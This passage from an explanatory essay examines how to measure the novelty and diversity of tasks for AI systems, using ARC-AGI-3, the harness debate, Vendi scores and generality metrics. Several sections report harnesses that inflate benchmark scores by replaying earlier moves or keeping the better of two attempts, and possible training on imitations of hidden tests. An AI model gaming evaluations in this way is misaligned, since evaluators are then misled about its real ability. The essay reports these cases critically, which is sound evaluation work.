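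Finally, a supply of new problems can be endless without requiring more ability. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, describe a process that keeps training an agent on new mazes while giving it more memory. The process could score high for novelty indefinitely, even if the agent could still do nothing except solve mazes. Counting the tasks on which the agent improves would not reveal this limit, since the agent might struggle with each new kind of maze before mastering it.

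A five-by-five grid has 557,568,000 different mazes with exactly one route between any two cells. A model could train on a million of them and still have seen fewer than one in 500. But a person who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach the exit of every one. A short program that follows this rule works in both training and the test, so the generalisation difficulty is zero, even though almost every maze is new. Chollet similarly criticises computer-generated test questions because a system that works out the program behind them can answer them all, so he wrote most of his own puzzles by hand.

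Jiang and colleagues suggest that a better measure might combine the novelty of a task with the agent's behaviour in it. One way to do this is to try the strategies that worked on earlier problems, unchanged, on the new one. In the maze example, the old strategy succeeds every time. If the old strategies fail on a new problem, and not just because of a slip, the problem is new to the system in the sense that matters for Barnett and Gillen's argument, however it is worded.

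## Tests made of problems the system has never seen

Test designers can write new problems and keep them secret, instead of scoring the novelty of existing ones. Chollet did this with ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles released in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1. He and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which added ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions, in March 2026.

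Each puzzle in the first two sets shows a few pairs of grids. A rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the games.

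### Secrecy, basic knowledge and human testers

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. The foundation has published 25 of them and keeps the rest in two hidden sets of 55. It uses one hidden set to test commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so a developer could in principle record the games. The foundation guards the other set more closely and uses it for an annual competition, in which entries run without internet access.

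The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so the foundation keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how uninformative those scores can be, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made.

A secret game about keys and doors would still favour a system that had read about hundreds of similar games. The designers therefore rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic understanding of the world that people have without special training. A player needs to know that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and an inside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

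The designers consider two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This practical test is related to Chollet's measure of new information, but it is lenient. Suppose each solution takes 400 lines of code and they share 360 lines. A joint program then needs 440 lines, which is only 45% shorter than 800, so the games count as different enough.

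The designers also need human testers, because a game that no AI system can finish may just be obscure. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans in the sense that some testers finished each one, though a typical person would not finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the public games, people finished 145 of the 342 games they started, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

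### One game from the first move to a plan

Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Depending on the game, these may include five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and its goal is to win, but not what winning involves. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

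In the game code-named cd82, the grid has a container, some paint and a small pattern in the top left corner. A sensible player starts by trying the keys and watching what changes. One key rotates the container, and another dips it in the paint. The player then has to infer the rule that the container's orientation decides which side gets the colour.

The player still has no goal, and it can't plan until it guesses that the pattern in the corner shows the desired result. It then compares the container with the pattern, turns the container so that the correct side will take the paint, and dips it. The game has six levels. As in all the games, the first is an easy lesson, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished it.

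ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models of spring 2026 failed at different points in this process. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed the rotation by its fourth action and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two observations and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a simulation of sand or as the colouring puzzle Flood-It. Both models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted actions on strategies from those games when they needed new ones.

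Success could also reinforce a model's mistakes. In another game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from the mistake. Finishing one level is therefore weak evidence that a system understands the game.

### How the score counts actions

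A patient system could pass many levels by trying everything, so the foundation scores the number of actions a system needs. For each level, the score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the human baseline, the number taken by the median player among those who completed the level. If the median player needs 10 actions, a system that needs 100 scores 1%. The foundation first used the second-best player as the baseline, but changed this because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. It caps the score for a level at 115% so that a shortcut on one level cannot make up for poor play on many others.

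Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on. Suppose a system takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game and fails the fifth. It earns 25% on each of those four levels, which have 10 of the 21 units of weight, so its score for the game is about 12%. If it had matched the baseline on those levels, it would have scored about 48%. The foundation stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline on a level, since it could earn no more than 4% there.

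Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for thinking for any length of time between moves or, if its harness allows, writing programs. The score therefore measures how much a system learns from each interaction with the game, regardless of how much computation the learning takes.

The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition played in a way that this scoring penalises. It trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those as it could in the hope of finding a winning sequence. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

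### The results of 2026

When the foundation released the full set of games in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

Scores rose quickly in the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in the same month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's new model, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. In a run with the second harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

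*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results, which the foundation announced on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with the provider's memory tools. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness.

| Month of report | Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
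| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Scores on the older puzzles made a similar jump in the competition, whose entrants build systems specially for the tests. The best system in 2025 solved 24.03% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about 20 cents each, according to the foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25%, and three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the main prize. The ARC-AGI-3 competition was harder. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 main prize.

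### Two readings of the harness gap

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both September tests, so the 37-point difference came from how each harness handled the model's memory. A language model usually reasons in private before answering. The standard harness deletes this reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its visible reply. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning between moves. When the record grows too long, it also replaces old material with a summary, a process called compaction.

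Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes most of Astra's score to the harness. Constantin cites runs with reasoning turned off, in which Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Constantin also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models were tested under different conditions.

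On the other reading, scores under the standard harness understated what the models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness erased GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier thinking, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its ordinary products and did not develop them for these games.

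The results favour OpenAI's reading in one important respect. Memory settings contain no information about a game's rules, so the model still has to discover them. The settings also cannot explain why Astra did so much better than Sol, because the gap was large under both sets of conditions. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on hidden ones. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

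Constantin's figure for reasoning turned off is also hard to interpret, because in the standard harness Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% with a low level of reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does more reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, turning reasoning off changed where the model reasoned as well as how much.

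The lower score still measures something useful. A system working on a project for months cannot keep every thought, so it has to judge which findings it will need later. The standard harness tests that judgement at every move. People in the foundation's study didn't face this test because they remembered their earlier thinking. However, they also had no written record. The foundation believes a future general AI should succeed under the standard conditions, and it now publishes both scores.

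Chollet does not accept harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. According to The Decoder, he accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they make comparisons between companies less exact, as long as the settings and costs are clear. An experiment supports his concern about specially built harnesses. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

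The same concern applies to many high scores on the public games. In July, three entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reported scores between 99% and 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. They reran games that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the higher score, so some results came from a second attempt. *Kepler* (2026) describes a harness whose final runs replayed moves from earlier practice, so its scores don't measure performance on a first encounter.

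### Learning a new game through notes

Competition entries have to learn the hidden games without help from people or the internet. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes Frieder's entry, one of the best, which learns them through its context and its own files. It runs for nine hours on a single graphics card, using an openly available language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that Frieder compressed to fit.

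The agent forms a hypothesis about a game's rules and tests it with a short batch of actions. It then records in files the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out, and any small programs it may reuse. These files remain when its context fills up, so it doesn't have to use actions repeating experiments.

This entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, a running ranking that precedes the final one. Frieder did not train the model's weights on any of the test games or give it a separately trained method of exploration, so the entry is direct evidence that a system can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by keeping notes. It is weaker evidence about where the skill of taking good notes comes from, because one of the two ARC-AGI-3 submissions Frieder selected switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results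 to many design and training choices together.

Astra's notes show a similar process in more detail. For one game with several coloured mechanisms, the model invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for moving mechanisms 8 and 10. In a different harness that let it run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding its way, added another for fighting when the guards became a problem, and wrote a third when it met moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This closely matches Barnett and Gillen's account of a system that works out its strategies as obstacles appear.

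### Efficiency, practice and the limits of the games

Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because its staff thought that even a system able to finish the games would have to explore far more than a person. This is still true of systems that search by brute force, but ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

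Counting actions somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over people. The foundation paid participants five dollars for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, so they had little reason to think for several minutes before pressing a key. Astra could do so without lowering its score. Astra needed less experience than people to learn the games, but it was more expensive. The run in which it beat the baseline on 96% of levels cost about $17,300, or $315 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid participants about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

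It is harder to tell whether the games were new to Astra. The earlier puzzles had lost much of their novelty by the time AI systems solved them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with much more computation, but OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Later, the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as grids of plain numbers. The prompt did not mention the test or its colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the puzzles' colour code.

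A developer can prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them. The model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two sets, whether or not developers intended it. One entry in the 2026 competition supports the idea that practice helps a lot on these puzzles. The model was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, even though it had only 76 million parameters, which leaves little room for general knowledge.

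Developers could do the same with ARC-AGI-3. They have 25 games to imitate and recorded moves from hundreds of human attempts, and they can program the games they invent to detect automatically when a model wins. The foundation tried to limit the benefit of such practice by making the hidden games unlike the public ones, but outsiders cannot check what Astra practised on. Either general progress or targeted practice could have caused the rise from less than 1% to 62.7% in six months.

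Leaks are a less likely explanation than practice. The systems in the competition's final ranking may have been trained on imitations of the hidden games, but they had no access to the games themselves. They ran offline on the more closely guarded set, and the best still scored 72.56%.

Practice on imitations could teach a model to test every key, to treat the first level as a lesson, and to treat a small pattern in a corner as a possible target, but it could not teach the rules of a game the model had never seen. In Chollet's terms, practice reduces the generalisation difficulty of the hidden games but does not eliminate it. A winning plan for cd82 is useless in a game with guards, though the method of finding a plan carries over. The results are therefore good evidence that current systems can work out new strategies on the spot, at least for games of this general kind.

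The games are simpler than research in other ways. The foundation stated at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and repeated this after Astra's success. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful observation can settle a question. An engineer who tests a steel sample once may have to test ten more to find out whether the first result was typical. The games also signal when a level is complete, whereas mistakes in research can go unnoticed for years.

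Unlike many research obstacles, every hidden game has a solution that its designers knew and that at least two people found in a single sitting. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI systems can create new ideas as well as apply existing ones.

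## Measuring how many different skills a task needs

The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games have different rules, but they all use the same kind of grid and the same few controls. They therefore test novelty far more than diversity. To measure diversity, researchers have to count the skills that a task's obstacles require, and the count depends on what they treat as one skill.

### Choosing the units

The number of skills a task needs depends on how finely the list of skills is divided. A project that needs a website, a database and a simulation of heat flow uses one skill if the list has a single entry for programming, and three if it has a separate entry for each. Both lists can be useful, but their counts can't be compared with each other.

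Psychologists face the same choice with human abilities. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of test results, arranges mental abilities in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with one general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. A task that uses all of them therefore needs one ability, 16 or more than 80, depending on which layer is counted. The 16 broad abilities include smell and touch, which may matter in a chemistry laboratory but not to a program that works only with text.

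Zhou and colleagues, whose atypicality scale rates how unusual a question is, offer one way to limit arbitrary splitting. They treat two kinds of demand as redundant if nobody could construct a task that is high on one and low on the other. The bottleneck argument similarly suggests counting two skills separately if a system could have one and lack the other. By that rule, programming is nearly one skill for an engineer who picks up any new language in a week, and several for a system that builds good websites but writes faulty simulations.

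### Rating the demands of a task

Besides atypicality, Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 17 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, with one scale each for the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and one for everyday life. The remaining scale, volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. It separates length from the other demands, since ten easy sums offer more chances for mistakes than one but require no more skill with numbers.

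A question's demand profile consists of its ratings on all 18 scales, each of which runs from 0 to 5+. In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for it might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for reasoning about quantities. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might get a 4 for logic and a 0 for understanding minds.

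The same scales can describe a model. Zhou and colleagues define its ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands gives a reason to expect success or failure. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because of the second scale, even though its abilities exceed the demands on the other three.

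To test such predictions, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the 16,108 questions and trained a simple statistical program to predict each model's successes from the demand ratings. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average, weighted towards the stronger models, was 0.84 for familiar kinds of question, 0.81 when they withheld whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the questions' wording also reached 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, but 0.79 on new tasks.

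Demand profiles thus carry over to new tasks better than wording does, though the fall to 0.75 is substantial. The fall was largest for models trained to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues attribute it partly to combinations of demands that were missing from the training questions, and a diverse research project is likely to contain such combinations. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This may be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar kinds of question, but AUROC is different from accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

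The ratings also show that a test's name is a poor guide to the skills it needs. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. According to Microsoft, one model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more.

The scales have two main gaps for research projects. First, their designers wrote them for single text questions. Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* shows that about a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection covering academic subjects from law to physics. Few of the questions require spatial reasoning or social understanding. Second, the knowledge scales are coarse. Mathematics, statistics and computer science share one scale, so a project that moves from proving a theorem to repairing a database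 may appear to need only one kind of knowledge.

### The effective number of skills

Once a project has a list of skills, one can simply count them. But a plain count gives a skill that takes ten minutes the same weight as one that takes a year. Ecologists have a similar problem with a forest in which nearly every tree is an oak, and their solution is an effective number of species. Applied to skills, the formula is

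$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where *p* is the share of the working time that each skill takes. The expression inside the brackets is the entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess which skill the project is using at a random moment. Taking the exponential turns the entropy back into a number of skills. If ten skills take 10% of the time each, the effective number is 10. If one skill takes 91% of the time and nine others take 1% each, the entropy is about 0.50 and the effective number is about 1.65.

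That low figure describes how the time is spent, but it understates how many skills a system needs. Suppose that an AI system is perfect at the main skill and has an independent 80% chance of having each of the other nine. If all ten are essential and nobody can help, it completes the project 13% of the time (0.8^9). It would be much more likely to complete a project that needed only one or two skills. The figure is a better guide to speed when people can supply the skills the system lacks, since making the main skill instant would speed up the project about elevenfold.

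The weight of rare skills can be adjusted. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of diversity measures in which a parameter *q*, called the order, controls how much rare items count. For completely different skills, these measures reduce to

$$N_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

and the entropy formula is the limit as *q* approaches 1. At order 0, every skill counts fully, however little time it takes.

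| Order *q* | Effective number of skills in the 91% project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.2 |

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, but the skill count for this project still varies from 8.2 to 3.4 within that range. Order 0 is the natural choice for a project that a system must finish alone, because a missing skill stops the work whether it takes 1% of the time or 50%. But the result then depends entirely on how finely someone has divided the list of skills.

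### Allowing for similar skills

Dividing programming into Python and R, two programming languages, adds an entry to the list but little diversity, since someone who knows one can soon learn the other. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that allows for this. The user supplies a similarity for every pair of items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. These numbers form a square table, K, with ones along the diagonal. The score is

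$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where the λs are the eigenvalues of K divided by the number of items, *n*. Eigenvalues measure how much of the variety in the table lies along each of several independent directions. They add up to 1 here, so they can take the place of the time shares in the earlier formula. If all the items are different, each eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*. If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1.

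Suppose a project needs Python, R and negotiation. Python and R have a similarity of 0.8, and negotiation has a similarity of 0 to both. The eigenvalues are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the score is about 2.35. Python and negotiation alone would score 2, so R adds only about a third of a skill.

A simpler measure, the average dissimilarity between items, becomes less useful as variety grows because each added kind of item raises it by less. For a large collection split equally among completely different kinds, it is about 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. The Vendi score equals the number of kinds in each case.

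A Vendi score is only as good as the similarity measure it uses. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, had a language model write sets of 50 programming exercises, each set with one theme, such as cooking, and one programming concept, such as loops. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the exercises. The usable exercises in a set had a Vendi score of about 8 with ordinary instructions, and about 12 when the model first had to brainstorm unusual ideas about the theme. Three teachers and tutors who sorted exercises by meaning made about 9 groups with ordinary instructions and 16 with brainstorming. The Vendi scores were in the same order as the human counts but tended to be lower.

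But every exercise in a set was supposed to require the same programming concept, so a student who had mastered loops could solve a whole set about loops. The scores mostly reflect how varied the exercises' stories are. A measure of skill diversity would need similarities based on how far the ability to do one task carries over to another. AI systems' results on many different tests are one source of this information.

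### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this more than a century ago and attributed it to a common factor, now called *g*. If the same is true of AI systems, a long list of required skills may overstate how diverse a task is, because a system that has some of the skills will probably have the rest.

Suppose ten tests have different names, but scores on any two of them correlate at 0.8 across a group of models. A single factor then accounts for 82% of the variation in the scores, since (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 0.82. Using these correlations as similarities gives a Vendi score of about 2.4, so the ten tests provide little more variety than two unrelated ones would.

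Researchers have used factor analysis to look for common factors in language models. Zhou and colleagues point out that the factors changed between studies a few months apart, as researchers added new models. They see this as a general weakness of methods that describe a population. The set of available models changes faster than human populations, which are fairly stable.

A common factor may also come from the choice of models. Among children aged three to twelve, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but few people would call them one ability. Among twelve-year-olds alone, most of the correlation disappears. A set of language models with very different sizes and release dates is like the mixed-age group. The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested answered between 10% and 84% of the questions correctly, and over such a range almost any two scores will rise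 together.

The same study contains evidence that some skills can develop separately. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Training models to reason at length improved their logic, work with quantities and understanding of other minds, even in a model with only 7 billion parameters. A developer can therefore produce a model that reasons well but knows relatively little. But Zhou and colleagues could predict success almost as well from six of their ratings as from all of them, which suggests that many of the ratings overlap in the tests used.

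Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Such a score is most informative when the underlying benchmark scores rise together. It is good at showing that one generation of models is stronger than the last, but less informative about leading models released around the same time. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, one of the fields that research projects most often need, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

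Other tests from the same period show similar differences. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that on long office assignments Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on analysis but worse on presentation. On a comparison page from the company, Astra and Fable 5.1 both score 53 overall, but in medicine and health Fable 5.1 scores 58 and Astra 52.

The common factor is compatible with these differences. Much of the progress between generations is shared across skills, so a system that is far ahead overall will usually be ahead in most of them. But a project needs particular skills, and the shared trend does not guarantee that any system has them all. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index.

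### Two summaries of a system's breadth

A common factor describes a group, so it does not show how general any one member is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) therefore devised a measure of a single system's generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. An assistant that does all simple tasks but no harder ones has high generality and low capability.

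The calculation starts from a curve, ψ(*h*), which gives the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

The spread measures how far the successes extend beyond a clean cut-off, and generality is its reciprocal:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 4. One system solves everything below difficulty 2 and nothing above it. Its capability is 2, its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. A specialist solves half the tasks at every level, because it solves every task in half the fields and none in the others. Its capability is also 2, but its spread is 2 and its generality is 0.5. Both systems would get the same average score on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each level.

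Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found such specialists when they compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on a test of finding the next or a missing letter in a series. Two of the programs, which looked for regular steps through the alphabet, had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series with this kind of pattern but failed on easy ones with a different kind. In a maze test with 496 people, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

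The metric avoids the problem of choosing units because it does not require a list of skills. However, it does require a measure of difficulty, which is just as hard to find for research. For example, it is not obvious whether negotiating with a steel producer is harder than deriving a formula. The result also depends on which tasks the test includes, so a system could be perfectly general over letter series and unable to do anything else. A low value shows that the system has gaps, but not where they are.

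*A Definition of AGI* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues does show where the gaps are. It adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, leaving out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and weighting ten others equally: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and 0 for storing long-term memories, though this result is now mainly of historical interest.

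The total hides GPT-5's score of 0% for storing memories. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and proposes a family of averages that penalize imbalance to different degrees. Combining them, Fourati puts GPT-5 at 24%, compared with 58% for the ordinary average. The family includes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30%, the ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

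The geometric mean fits the bottleneck argument better than an ordinary average, but Fourati's exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16% depends on the number chosen. The penalty for a weak skill is also the same for every task. A failure to store memories is serious in a year-long project but may not matter in an hour-long one. Hearing counts as much as mathematics, although many research projects don't involve hearing.

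The ten scores also treat handling novelty as one ability among ten. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that breadth in this definition means covering several domains, not transferring skills to unfamiliar conditions. Problems that a system cannot solve from habit fall under on-the-spot reasoning, which makes up a tenth of the total. In a research project, however, a new problem can arise in any of the skills, and a system that reasons well about unfamiliar puzzles may still be unable to handle an unfamiliar kind of image.

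A list of separate abilities is more useful than either summary for a particular project because one can compare it with what the project requires. The generality metric is more useful when future obstacles are unknown, since a system that succeeds at everything up to some difficulty is easier to rely on than one with uneven abilities.

### Rating one project for both properties

Suppose a small company makes biodegradable plant pots that crack after three weeks. It wants to know why, and to find a mixture that lasts eight weeks. The table gives an invented list of the obstacles, the main skill each requires, and the time a competent person would need. It also rates how novel each obstacle is for one imaginary AI system. A 0 means the system already knows a method that works unchanged, a 1 means it knows a method that needs adjusting, a 2 means it has to combine methods in a way that is new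 to it, and a 3 means no method it knows will work.

| Obstacle | Main skill | Hours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier work on plant fibres | Literature search | 30 | 0 |
| Recording the weight and moisture of 200 pots | Programming | 60 | 0 |
| Seeing where cracks begin inside a wet pot wall | Experimental design | 50 | 3 |
| Separating the effect of moisture from differences between batches | Statistics | 30 | 1 |
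| Getting the fibre supplier to disclose a change in its process | Negotiation | 5 | 1 |
| Writing instructions for the factory | Writing | 25 | 0 |

The project needs six skills, and their shares of the 200 hours give an effective number of 5.1 skills. Its novelty, averaged over the hours, is 0.93 out of 3. The two numbers can be multiplied to give a single figure, 4.7, but two quite different invented projects have the same product.

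| Project | Effective number of skills | Average novelty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant pots | 5.10 | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| Moving an office to another city | 9.40 | 0.50 | 4.7 |
| Proving a theorem, with some programming | 1.58 | 3.00 | 4.7 |

An office agent with many routine skills might manage the move but make no progress on the theorem, while a theorem prover that can also write programs might do the reverse. Neither would finish the plant pot project, because the office agent cannot see inside the wet wall and the theorem prover cannot negotiate with the supplier. Adding the two ratings, or giving them different weights, would produce other ties of the same kind.

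Help can also lower one rating without lowering the other. If the company rents a scanner that shows cracks inside wet material, the most novel obstacle becomes routine, but the project still needs six skills. If a manager calls the supplier, the system needs only five skills, but it still has to invent a way to see the cracks.

Even the average novelty can be misleading. Suppose the experiment needs only an adjusted method, but the supplier refuses every familiar approach, so the two obstacles exchange ratings. The average falls by almost half, to 0.48, because negotiation takes only five hours. The system still cannot finish the project without doing something it has no method for, now in a different skill. A rating meant to predict success should therefore give the most novel obstacle for each skill, as well as the number of skills.

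## New mathematics as a test of novelty

Proving a conjecture that nobody has proved is a task with high novelty and low diversity. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. These results are the best evidence so far on how the systems handle novel obstacles.

### What an open problem can test

The designers of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games knew how to win them, but nobody has a solution to an open mathematical problem, so no training text can contain one. Researchers can therefore rule out copying without seeing a company's secret training data.

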